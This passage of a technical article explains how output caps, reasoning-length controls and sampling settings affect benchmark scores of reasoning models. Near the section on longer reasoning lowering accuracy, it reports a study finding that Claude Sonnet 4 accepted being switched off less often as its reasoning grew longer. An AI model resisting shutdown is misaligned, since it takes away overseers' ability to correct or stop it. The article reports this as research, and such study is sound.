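When output is capped at 256 tokens, Llama-3.3 70B leads GPT-OSS by 14 points, but at 4,096 tokens it trails by 17. Qwen-3 32B, which reasons at length before it answers, climbs from last place to second with the higher cap. Guedes de Souza and Panisson checked both leads with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and found them far too large to be chance.

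The leader also changes on GPQA, but less convincingly. Llama-3 8B, the smallest model, leads at 512 tokens with 21.2%. Random guessing would score 25% because each question has four options, so this lead reflects the ability to answer within the cap more than knowledge of science. Llama-3.3 70B leads at 1,024 tokens with 40.9%. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS leads it by 51.0% to 50.0%, a difference of about two questions.

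Even at 4,096 tokens, the cap cut off Qwen-3 32B on 59.7% of the GPQA questions, compared with 0.5% for Llama-3.3 70B. If every answer Qwen finished had been right, it would have scored 40.3%, still well behind the two leaders.

These caps are far below current practice. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists the settings that developers used to test 21 open reasoning models on AIME 2024. Seventeen were capped at 32,768 tokens, eight times the highest cap in this experiment. Three were capped at about 3,000, and the list gives no figure for the last one. The reversals on GSM8K matter to someone who needs short answers, but they do not show that published rankings are wrong.

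### Three ways to score the same responses

Counting truncated responses as wrong mixes the ability to solve a problem with the ability to do so briefly. Guedes de Souza and Panisson therefore also scored each model on only the responses it had finished. This second score tends to overstate the ability of wordy models, because a model is more likely to finish the questions that are easy for it.

Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. A concise model finishes all 100 and gets 54 easy and 20 hard ones right, scoring 74%. A wordy model finishes only 55 easy questions and 5 hard ones, and gets 49 of the easy ones and 2 of the hard ones right. If only finished responses count, the wordy model scores 85%, although its accuracy is lower on both the easy questions (89% against 90%) and the hard ones (40% against 50%).

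To remove this bias, Guedes de Souza and Panisson compared the models on only the questions that all four had finished. At 4,096 tokens, 1,264 of the GSM8K questions qualify, and GPT-OSS still leads Qwen-3 32B by 95.9% to 93.2%. On GPQA only 71 questions remain, on which GPT-OSS scores 85.9% and Qwen 64.8%, with a margin of error of about ±11 points for Qwen because the sample is so small. These 71 questions are also unusually easy, since GPT-OSS scored only 51.0% on the full set. Qwen finished only about 80 GPQA questions, so it largely determined which ones were left. This scoring mostly excludes the questions that require long reasoning.

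On MATH-500 with a 4,096-token cap, the leading model depends on the scoring. GPT-OSS leads on all questions with 71%, but Qwen-3 32B leads with 86.7% on the questions that all four models finished. Guedes de Souza and Panisson conclude that GPT-OSS led on the full set because it finished more often, not because it reasoned better. That is plausible, but Qwen's lead covers only questions it could answer within the cap. Comparing the two models' reasoning on the other questions would require a higher cap.

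### Right answers that turned wrong

Some answers changed from right to wrong as the cap rose. The share of questions affected ranged from 3.6% for GPT-OSS on GSM8K to 25.8% for Llama-3 8B on GPQA. Leaving out truncated responses reduced Qwen's share on GSM8K from 11.7% to 3.3%, but the share for Llama-3 8B on GPQA fell only to 19.1%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found 1,193 pairs of finished responses in which a model was right under the lower cap and wrong under the higher one. They call this genuine overthinking, in which extra tokens lead a model away from a correct line of reasoning.

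Their data do not support this explanation. The cap is a setting in the software that runs the model and is not part of the model's input. At temperature zero, a response that finishes within 1,024 tokens should be identical under a 4,096-token cap. If it differs, something other than the cap must have changed.

The most likely cause is the software and hardware that ran the models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) shows that temperature zero does not guarantee identical text. In one test, a response changed from its 58th token onwards when the same prompt ran in a batch of eight instead of alone. In another, switching between two implementations of the same calculation changed the text for 55% of the prompts. Guedes de Souza and Panisson ran Llama-3 8B through three cloud providers, more than they used for any other model, and it accounts for 712 of their 1,193 pairs.

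When Verma raised the output cap for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens on a single system, only 7 of 1,319 answers changed, and one of those went from right to wrong. Longer reasoning may well lead models to replace correct answers with wrong ones, but changing only the cap cannot show how often this happens.

### Truncation at longer response lengths

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* avoids this noise in its six-model test by generating each response only once, with a cap of 256,000 tokens, and simulating the lower caps. Responses longer than a simulated cap counted as wrong, and the rest kept their original grades. The table gives accuracy over all questions in four mathematics benchmarks, with caps in thousands of tokens.

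| Model | Average tokens used | 256K | 32K | 16K | 8K | 4K | 1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 18,099 | 92.2% | 80.0% | 55.9% | 38.5% | 21.0% | 0.1% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 4,844 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 90.4% | 73.8% | 58.6% | 6.9% |
| Hunyuan3 | 12,384 | 89.6% | 81.5% | 70.7% | 60.6% | 46.3% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-Next | 8,619 | 89.4% | 88.0% | 77.3% | 60.2% | 42.8% | 7.6% |
| GLM-Air | 12,125 | 89.0% | 86.1% | 71.7% | 49.6% | 28.3% | 2.4% |
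| Step-Flash | 13,907 | 87.3% | 80.2% | 71.7% | 63.2% | 53.4% | 25.8% |

Output caps can change how models rank, even at realistic lengths. Qwen-3.6-Plus ranks first with 256,000 tokens and last at every lower cap, including 32,000, which is roughly the cap that most developers on Hochlehnert and colleagues' list used. On AIME alone, its score falls from 90.0% with 256,000 tokens to 56.7% with 32,000. Step-Flash ranks last with 256,000 tokens and first with 1,000.

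How much a model loses under a token cap depends on how many of its responses fit, so average length is only a rough guide. Step-Flash uses more tokens on average than GLM-Air, yet it scores almost 14 points higher with a cap of 8,000 tokens. Its answers are short on MATH-500 (4,502 tokens on average) and very long on AIME (31,432), while GLM-Air's lengths vary less (6,564 and 22,320).

Simulated caps take little compute because one set of responses yields the whole curve. They also rule out the reversals in the previous experiment, since a higher cap can only restore a response's original grade. However, they count every overlong response as wrong, even if it had already stated the right answer. A real cap with a lenient grading program would mark fewer of these responses wrong. Simulation also can't show how a model would perform if the evaluator told it the limit or made it answer when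 it reached the limit.

### Choosing a cap

Verma tested Qwen3-8B on the GSM8K questions with its reasoning mode off, under output caps from 8 to 1,024 tokens.

| Cap | Accuracy | Truncated responses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

In a second sweep, accuracy was 93.25% with caps of both 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 4,096. Raising the cap from 1,024 to 4,096 increased the average output length only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens.

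This plateau holds only for one model, in one mode, on one set of easy problems. With reasoning mode on and a cap of 256 tokens, the same model scored 8.4% and finished none of its responses. In Guedes de Souza and Panisson's experiment, Qwen-3 32B gained 12 points on the same benchmark between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. Verma therefore recommends finding the plateau on a sample of questions and repeating the search whenever the model, prompt, task or reasoning mode changes.

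The truncation rate limits how much a cap can lower a model's score. Let s(c) be the score under a cap of c tokens and t(c) the share of responses the cap cuts off, and suppose that all truncated responses score zero. Removing the cap would leave the finished responses unchanged and at best make every truncated one correct, so the uncapped score lies between s(c) and s(c) + t(c). If model A scores 80% and model B scores 76%, B might overtake A without the cap if 6% of B's responses were truncated, but not if only 1% were.

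Together with the simulated caps, this gives a practical rule:

1. Run every model on a sample of the questions, in the mode and at the effort setting of the real test, with the highest affordable cap.
2. Use the recorded lengths to calculate each model's score and truncation rate at lower caps.
3. Choose the lowest cap at which every model's score has levelled off and its truncation rate is well below the smallest difference that matters.
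4. Give all the models that cap, and report their truncation rates with their scores.

The wordiest model on the hardest benchmark will usually determine how high the cap needs to be. Some responses may be truncated at any cap, because some models get stuck. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, a model trained on shortened reasoning traces repeated the same faulty subtraction 286 times until it hit the cap. A higher cap would not have helped, so it is fair to count such a response as wrong. If truncation persists at a high cap, it is worth reading some of the unfinished responses to see whether the model was still making progress.

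### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, token limits became part of an argument about whether reasoning models can reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move and could use up to 64,000 tokens. They solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that size, their reasoning traces began to get shorter, although they had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution algorithm made little difference. The researchers concluded that the models had hit a fundamental limit in their reasoning.

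Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which named the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. He argued that the test treated a failure to write out a long answer as a failure to reason. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so with enough disks the required list exceeds any output cap. Some models' answers included a note that the list was being cut short to save space. When Lawsen asked models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they could write one. He also pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles, in which pairs of people must cross in a small boat, had no solution.

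The objection about impossible puzzles is plainly right, but token limits explain only part of the results. If each move takes about ten tokens, listing the moves for 10 disks takes about 10,000 tokens, for 12 disks about 41,000, and for 13 disks about 82,000. A cap of 64,000 makes 13 disks impossible, and perhaps 12 if the model also works through the moves in its trace. But the models began failing at around 8 to 10 disks. They also failed a river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves.

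A response is harder to classify when the model stops early to save space, because it is incomplete even though no cap cut it off. Whether it counts as a reasoning failure depends on what the test measures. Apple's version measured whether a model can carry out a long procedure without a mistake, while Lawsen's measured whether it knows the procedure.

Later in 2025, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the token-limit explanation more directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so no single response had to contain the full list of moves. The models still had trouble at around eight disks. On solvable river-crossing puzzles, however, they succeeded with more than 100 pairs.

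## Ways to hold reasoning length equal

Two models with the same output cap may produce reasoning of very different lengths. Evaluators who want a closer match can cut short or extend the reasoning, use models trained to keep to a length, use the developer's settings, or adjust the scores afterwards. These methods differ in what information the model is given about the limit and in which quantity they make equal.

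### Stopping or prolonging a trace

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing in *s1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces to produce s1-32B, then controlled the length of its reasoning during generation. To stop the reasoning, the software inserts the end-of-reasoning marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gives its current best answer. To prolong the reasoning, the software blocks that marker and adds "Wait". In one example, s1-32B had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to answer. After "Wait", it rechecked the word and found the third.

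The model gets no warning before the limit takes effect. If the evaluator only cuts off long traces, the maximum reasoning length is equal, but the number of tokens used can still differ because some traces end before the limit. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes a stricter version, which keeps adding "Wait" until the trace reaches an exact number of tokens, then lets the model answer.

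Forcing an answer recovers much of the accuracy lost to truncation. *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B with a total limit of about 4,000 tokens, with and without forced answers. Forcing raised accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME, 14.5 points on LiveCodeBench (a set of programming problems) and 56.2 points on GPQA-Diamond. Some of the GPQA-Diamond gain must come from guessing, since random guesses score 25% on that benchmark.

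The answer also takes tokens, which can skew the comparison. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), the forced runs stopped reasoning after 512 tokens but had 2,012 tokens in total, while the unforced runs had 512 for reasoning and answer combined. The forced runs produced far more readable answers, but the paper acknowledges that the larger allowance may account for some of this.

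Muennighoff and colleagues also tried stating the limit in the prompt. They tested each method in five runs and measured control as the share of runs that stayed within the limit. Control was 100% for budget forcing, but in the prompt a token limit achieved 40% and a limit on reasoning steps 60%. s1-32B could not count tokens reliably, even after training to do so, and it wrote longer steps when it was allowed fewer of them.

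Another method is to keep sampling until a response fits within a token limit. Muennighoff and colleagues found that, with this method, s1-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell as the limit rose. They suspect that the model was on the right track from the start in the short responses, while the long ones contained mistakes and backtracking. Selecting short responses would therefore make short reasoning look more effective than it is. The method also takes many attempts, an average of 655 per response at a limit of 3,500 tokens.

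### Matching question by question

A single token limit for a whole benchmark can match two methods' average length without matching their lengths on each question. Suppose a concise method uses 1,000 tokens on an easy question and 9,000 on a hard one. Stopping the original model at the average of 5,000 tokens gives it more than it needs on the easy question but cuts it off on the hard one.

In *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model's internal activations to make it reason more tersely works better than cutting the original model's reasoning short. For each question, they stopped the original model at the average length of the terse responses, then inserted a final-answer cue and allowed ten more tokens. At four strengths of the intervention, the modified model scored between 8.2 and 11.4 points higher on average.

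The match slightly favours the terse version. The original model was capped at the terse version's average length, and some of its responses were shorter than the cap, so it used fewer tokens overall. Lin and colleagues omitted this comparison on LiveCodeBench because ten tokens are too few to write a program. *Budget Internalization* shows that forcing can help on programming problems too, presumably if the model has enough tokens left to write the code.

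### Models trained to keep to a length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to follow an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens." During RL, each question came with a random target between 100 and 4,000 tokens. The reward for the first version, L1-Exact, was

r = 1[correct] − 0.0003 · |n_target − n_used|,

where 1[correct] is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction costs 0.3. The second version, L1-Max, treats the target as an upper limit:

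r = 1[correct] · clip(0.0003 · (n_target − n_used) + 0.5, 0, 1).

A correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, one that is 1,000 tokens under earns 0.8, and one that is about 1,670 tokens over earns nothing.

On mathematics benchmarks, the average length of L1's responses was within about 3% of the target, but on other kinds of questions the error was 20% to 40%. These errors are for the average length, so responses that are too long and too short can cancel out. An evaluator who needs equal lengths on every question also needs to check how much individual lengths vary.

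With targets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than its starting model did under budget forcing. The gap includes the effect of L1's 700 to 820 additional training steps, in which it practised giving short answers, so it doesn't measure how much budget forcing understates the original model's ability.

*BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) inserts a special token into the model's output after each eighth of the budget as a reminder, much like the countdown in Anthropic's task budgets. The training reward includes a length term that drops to zero once a response exceeds its budget by a quarter. After a first stage of RL with a budget of 6,000 tokens, 47.0% of responses to MATH-500 finished within 2,000 tokens. After further stages with budgets down to 2,000, 86.8% did.

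On AIME 2024, the trained model scored about the same as the original. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, it scored 16.3% and the original scored 14.8%. Both scored 28.9% with 10,000 tokens.

Larger models have also been trained to control their reasoning length. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes adding both of L1's rewards, with limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Users of such a model can easily choose a point on the score curve. But the method is of little use for comparing two existing models, because retraining them to control length changes the models being tested.

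### Effort settings and requested budgets

Most evaluators of commercial models can use only the controls the developer offers, and these differ between models. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026), a study of legal decisions, lists the options for five models on one platform. No setting was available for all five. GPT-5.4 accepted five effort levels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro accepted "none", "high" and "extra high", and Claude Opus 4.6 accepted a token count.

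Even setting a token budget may have little effect on how many tokens a model uses. In *ReasonLab*, the reasoning budgets were 1,024 tokens at low effort, 8,192 at medium and 24,576 at high, and models used 7% to 20% of the medium budget. The eightfold increase from low to medium added only 342 to 788 reasoning tokens per question and 0.5 to 2.1 points of accuracy.

Other experiments show several ways in which a request can fail:

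- The model may ignore the number. Verma found that Qwen3-8B used 433 reasoning tokens when the prompt requested 256, and 735 when it requested 1,024. Accuracy was the same.
- The platform may convert the number into something else. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 reasoning tokens whether the request was for 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192. The platform had turned each request into an effort level.
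- The limit may apply to a smaller unit than the evaluator has in mind. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 either 4,000 or 32,000 reasoning tokens per request. The median turn used 387 tokens under the small limit and 420 under the large one, so the paper treats the two settings as repeated samples of one model.

Some effort settings do change reasoning length. In *HireWatch* (2026), which tested models on employment law, all three models reasoned more at high effort than at low, and the reasoning text of Claude Sonnet 4.6 roughly tripled in length. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found almost no change on arithmetic and somewhat larger changes on logic tasks. Its explanation is that the setting mostly limits how long a trace may get, while training determines how much the model writes on each question.

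Switching reasoning off does not guarantee a common baseline either. *ReasonLab* found that GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when the evaluators requested no reasoning, using an average of 1,369 tokens on those questions. Marie (2026), in *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens*, reports that several recent "Instruct" models, which are sold as non-reasoning, write thousands of tokens of self-questioning on AIME problems before they answer. One of them, Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, scored nearly 30 points higher on AIME than the earlier Qwen3 with its reasoning mode off. Some of that gain presumably came from the longer responses.

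An effort level is therefore best treated as a label for the product users get when they choose it. Only the logged token counts show how much reasoning went into the score.

### Better reasoning or earlier stopping

When a new prompt or setting gives the same accuracy with fewer tokens, the model may be reasoning more efficiently, or it may just be stopping sooner after it reaches its answer. Plotting final accuracy against final length cannot distinguish these two explanations. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) distinguishes them by comparing answers after the same number of reasoning tokens.

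They ran each question with and without the control, cut both traces at the same point and closed the reasoning. They then took the answer letter to which the model gave the highest probability. They used the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions and 500 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects.

A prompt that asked Qwen3-14B to be concise and stated a token limit shortened typical traces by 12% to 17%. When traces were cut off at the same length, the prompt changed accuracy by −0.9 to +2.0 points, with no consistent direction. The prompt mostly made the model stop sooner. The size of the limit hardly mattered, since raising it from 512 to 16,384 tokens lengthened the median GPQA trace only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens.

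A different instruction, to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer, did better. On MMLU-Pro, it raised accuracy after 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5%. It made more traces finish by then, but accuracy also rose by 2.7 points in the pairs where neither trace had finished, so the early reasoning itself had become somewhat more useful. At 2,048 tokens the gain had shrunk to 1.0 point and could have been due to chance.

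Carlon and colleagues also tested the effort settings of OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They let the model finish at low or medium effort, then cut the high-effort trace for the same question to the same length. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. The comparison favors lower effort because only the high-effort trace was cut short.

To see where the advantage came from, they cut all the traces at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs by which traces had finished. The total difference in accuracy is then

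Δ = Σ_g w_g · d_g,

where w_g is the share of pairs in group g and d_g is the difference in accuracy within that group. Pairs in which only the lower-effort trace had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points. Pairs in which neither had finished contributed between −1.0 and +3.2. Low effort was mainly better at 512 tokens because it was done by then, and high effort could overtake it when it had time to finish.

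A similar design can test whether a partial trace is worth keeping. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) cuts a trace after t tokens, lets the model continue for B more, and compares the result with a fresh attempt of t + B tokens. Without the fresh attempt, a success rate that rises with t might only mean that the remaining work now fits in B tokens.

### Adjusting for length afterwards

Evaluators can also leave the models alone and correct the scores. The best-known example is from 2024 and concerns the length of the visible answer. AlpacaEval's judge, which compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, favoured longer ones. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's choices:

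P(model m wins on instruction x) = logistic( θ_m − θ_b + φ · tanh(Δ/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ).

Here logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

- θ_m − θ_b is the difference in overall quality between the model and the baseline b.
- Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is its standard deviation, and φ measures how strongly the judge's choice depends on it. The tanh function levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from extra length.
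- γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and ψ_m − ψ_b allows the two models to respond to it differently.

The adjusted win rate comes from setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline but writes longer answers, which adds 0.6 inside the brackets. Its raw win rate is about 65%, and its adjusted win rate is 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking models to be concise or detailed. The raw win rate of one GPT-4 version ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its adjusted rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. For Claude 2.1, the adjustment narrowed the range only from 15 points to 12. It also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues also restrained φ, because otherwise a developer could cut short its model's bad answers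 and the adjustment would attribute their losses to brevity.

This approach does not transfer easily to reasoning traces. Length biases the judge in AlpacaEval, but the extra tokens in a reasoning trace may help produce the right answer to a mathematics problem. Such a regression could also make reasoning look harmful when it helps, because questions differ in difficulty.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, a more recent study of whether reasoning reduces cognitive biases in models, also uses regression but changes the inputs. It runs each model at several requested budgets, then fits a line for each model between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the tokens used, within the range that the model produced. Using actual token counts avoids assuming that the model followed the requested budget. The method still needs variation in length, and GPT-5.1 produced only two levels, no reasoning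 and about 117 tokens.

### Outside the conditions of training

The main objection to holding reasoning length equal is that it tests models under conditions they weren't trained for. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), which tests models on a guessing game, rejects matched token counts because they "would place models at non-native settings". The plan was instead to run each model at its own highest effort setting and report token use as a result. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash had to run at medium because at high effort it spent up to 61,000 tokens on a single call and ran into its 64,000-token limit before finishing its answer.

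The objection has limited force against stopping a trace early. When Carlon and colleagues applied their forced-answer method to finished traces, it gave the model's own answer in at least 98.3% of cases. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B's forced accuracy rose from 60.0% at 512 tokens to 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192, close to the 76.8% it reached with complete traces. Using a trace from another question lowered accuracy by about 18 points, so the answers depended on the reasoning.

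A forced answer may still understate what an unfinished trace contains. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), a separate model read traces cut at 1,500 tokens and chose an answer. On average, it beat the original models' forced answers by 2.9 points under one forcing method and by 7.2 under another. The two methods were used with different models, which may explain part of the difference. The separate model may also have used knowledge that was not in the traces.

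Prolonging a trace is much less reliable. For s1-32B, adding "Wait" raised the AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gain levelled off with more repetitions, and too many could send the model into loops. Lin and colleagues tried this on four other reasoning models. The table shows their accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, with average token counts in brackets.

| Model | Normal | One "Wait" | Two | Three |
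|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 46.6% (6,189) | 45.9% (9,376) | 45.6% (13,847) | 43.9% (18,295) |
| R1-Distill 32B | 61.1% (5,493) | 61.5% (6,672) | 59.5% (9,529) | 57.6% (14,058) |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.1% (8,379) | 59.8% (8,489) | 59.2% (8,954) | 59.7% (9,459) |
| QwQ-32B | 62.7% (7,969) | 63.8% (8,369) | 63.2% (8,824) | 62.8% (9,705) |

The two distilled models used between two and three times as many tokens and got worse. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports no clear benefit for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and some harm to a 70-billion one. In *SUBTOKENTEST*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) forced R1-Distill 7B to use set numbers of tokens on DNA and protein sequences, and its results peaked at about 2,048 tokens and then declined. In their main test, without forcing, it had averaged 2,247 tokens on such tasks.

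*Budget Internalization* is the most directly relevant paper for comparisons of RL methods. It trained a model with RL under a fixed 4,000-token budget and then forced the model to write more. The extra tokens did not restore the gains that the original model got from longer reasoning. Padding the shorter model's traces with "Wait" until the token counts match therefore does not equalise the amount of useful reasoning.

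### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Comparing models at a single reasoning length can also mislead because scores on some tasks fall as reasoning gets longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks to find out when this happens. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks for the number of fruits, which is always two.

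"Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute" varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled set-up, the prompt requested more or less reasoning through phrases such as "think harder" and a token budget. In the natural set-up, the prompt didn't mention length, and five responses to each question were ranked from shortest to longest. On the counting task, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% as its reasoning got longer in both set-ups. On questions with five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its reasoning got longer, but only in the natural set-up.

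The natural set-up compares responses to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain the decline. But it has the same weakness as sampling until a response is short. Distraction may make a model both write more and answer wrongly, in which case the extra length doesn't cause the errors. The result for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy, because accuracy also fell when the prompt determined the length. However, a request to think harder might itself suggest that the question has a catch.

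When Claude Opus 4 predicted students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led it to rely less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it a few worked examples largely corrected this. Longer reasoning can also affect measures other than accuracy. When asked about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning and in 47% with the most reasoning.

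Gema and colleagues found no such decline on GSM8K and three other standard arithmetic benchmarks, so their tasks show that the curve can fall but don't establish that it usually does. Newer studies find declines on more ordinary problems. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) puts the turning point at about 2,000 tokens for easy problems and 8,000 for hard ones. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), which covers eight models and four benchmarks, models often had a higher overall success rate at higher effort but failed some tasks they had solved at lower effort. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes this harmful overthinking from wasteful overthinking, in which the model keeps writing but its answer stays right. Only harmful overthinking lowers a score, and only a test at several lengths can detect it.

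### Which control to use

| Question | Control | What it makes equal |
|---|---|---|
| What can each model answer by a deadline? | Stop the trace and force an answer, counting the answer's tokens | Maximum tokens per question |
| Is a concise method better than cutting the original model short? | Force answers at the concise method's length on each question | Token limit on each question |
| Has a prompt or setting improved the reasoning, or only ended it sooner? | Compare forced answers at several points, separating finished from unfinished traces | Tokens reasoned so far |
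| What will users get from a product? | Use the developer's effort settings and log the tokens | Nothing, so report tokens with scores |
| Which written answers does a judge prefer, length aside? | Adjust win rates by regression | Answer length, statistically |

To compare a model before and after RL, the evaluator can stop both versions at the same series of lengths and force them to answer. This works up to the length at which the version with shorter outputs normally finishes. Beyond that, appending "Wait" to make it keep reasoning is a poor use of the remaining tokens. If the original model finishes in 1,000 tokens and the retrained one in 16,000, it is fairer to use the other 15,000 tokens to give the original model more attempts at the question.

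## Temperature, random seeds and repeated runs

Even after an evaluator has matched two models' caps and reasoning lengths, a second run of the same test usually gives different scores, because language models generate text partly at random. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a number zᵢ, and the software converts these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

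where T is the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the leading tokens, and a high one spreads it out. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding. A second setting, top-p, removes unlikely tokens. The software keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales them to sum to 100%. The table shows what happens to three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1.

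| Setting | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.8 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A model samples thousands of tokens to produce a reasoning trace, and one different token early on can lead to a different solution. Evaluators therefore repeat a test with different seeds, the numbers that start the random-number generator, to see how much the score varies.

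No temperature is best for every question. In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) typically sampled 1,500 responses per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four open models. Almost every question followed one of two patterns. Either the model always solved it at temperature zero and did worse as the temperature rose, or it always failed at zero, improved up to some temperature and then declined. In the second case, a little randomness helps the model avoid a wrong answer it would otherwise give every time.

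### How much scores vary

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. To measure how much scores vary on small tests like this, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine open models (1.5 or 7 billion parameters) 20 times each, changing only the seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds.

The upper figure of 15 points is too high to be a standard deviation on AIME. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score is at most 9.1 points, which occurs when it has a 50% chance of getting each question right. The 15 points are probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs. In the paper's final results, which use ten seeds, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 range from 0 to 8.9 points, and most are between 3 and 7 points, or about one or two questions.

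Hochlehnert and colleagues also changed the test conditions one at a time.

| What they changed | Range tested | Largest shift in score |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 | 15 points |
| Top-p | 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1 | 8 points |
| Hardware | Five computing clusters | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | Two frameworks | 4.5 points |

Some of these shifts must be chance. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, the standard deviation of a ten-run average is about 1.7. The highest and lowest of eleven such averages would typically be 5.5 points apart even if temperature had no effect, and for five clusters the gap would be about 4 points. The table also shows the largest shift for any model, which exaggerates the usual effect. Temperature probably matters, but the evidence for top-p and hardware is weaker. The software comparison used only three seeds and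 two models, one of which showed no change.

These were small models from early 2025, but later experiments also found large variation. Mu and colleagues ran each model 64 times on AIME 2024 and found a gap of more than 20 points between the best and worst runs of one 1.5-billion-parameter model. Scores were unstable in models of up to 32 billion parameters. Mu and colleagues attribute the instability to questions that a model solves between 20% and 80% of the time, which are more common in AIME than in the larger benchmarks they tested. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026) reports that standard deviations over eight runs were less than 5 points on AIME, less than 2 on GPQA and less than 0.5 on its other benchmarks.

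Commercial models' scores also vary between runs. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, 30 times on each of six benchmarks. On one benchmark, which requires combining facts from several documents, OpenAI's o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of head-to-head runs, so a comparison based on one run of each model would fail to show o4-mini ahead about one time in eight.

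The effect of temperature differs between models. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on engineering tasks at temperatures from 0 to 1. As temperature rose, two Gemma 4 models hardly changed, gpt-oss-20b improved when it reasoned at medium effort, and the others got worse when they answered without reasoning. Temperature can also change how often a model hits its output cap. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), a version of Qwen3-32B compressed to 2 bits per parameter hit the cap in 26.2% of its responses at temperature 0 and in 13.2% at 0.6. Its average response shortened from 10,248 tokens to 7,325, and its accuracy rose from 60.6% to 65.0%.

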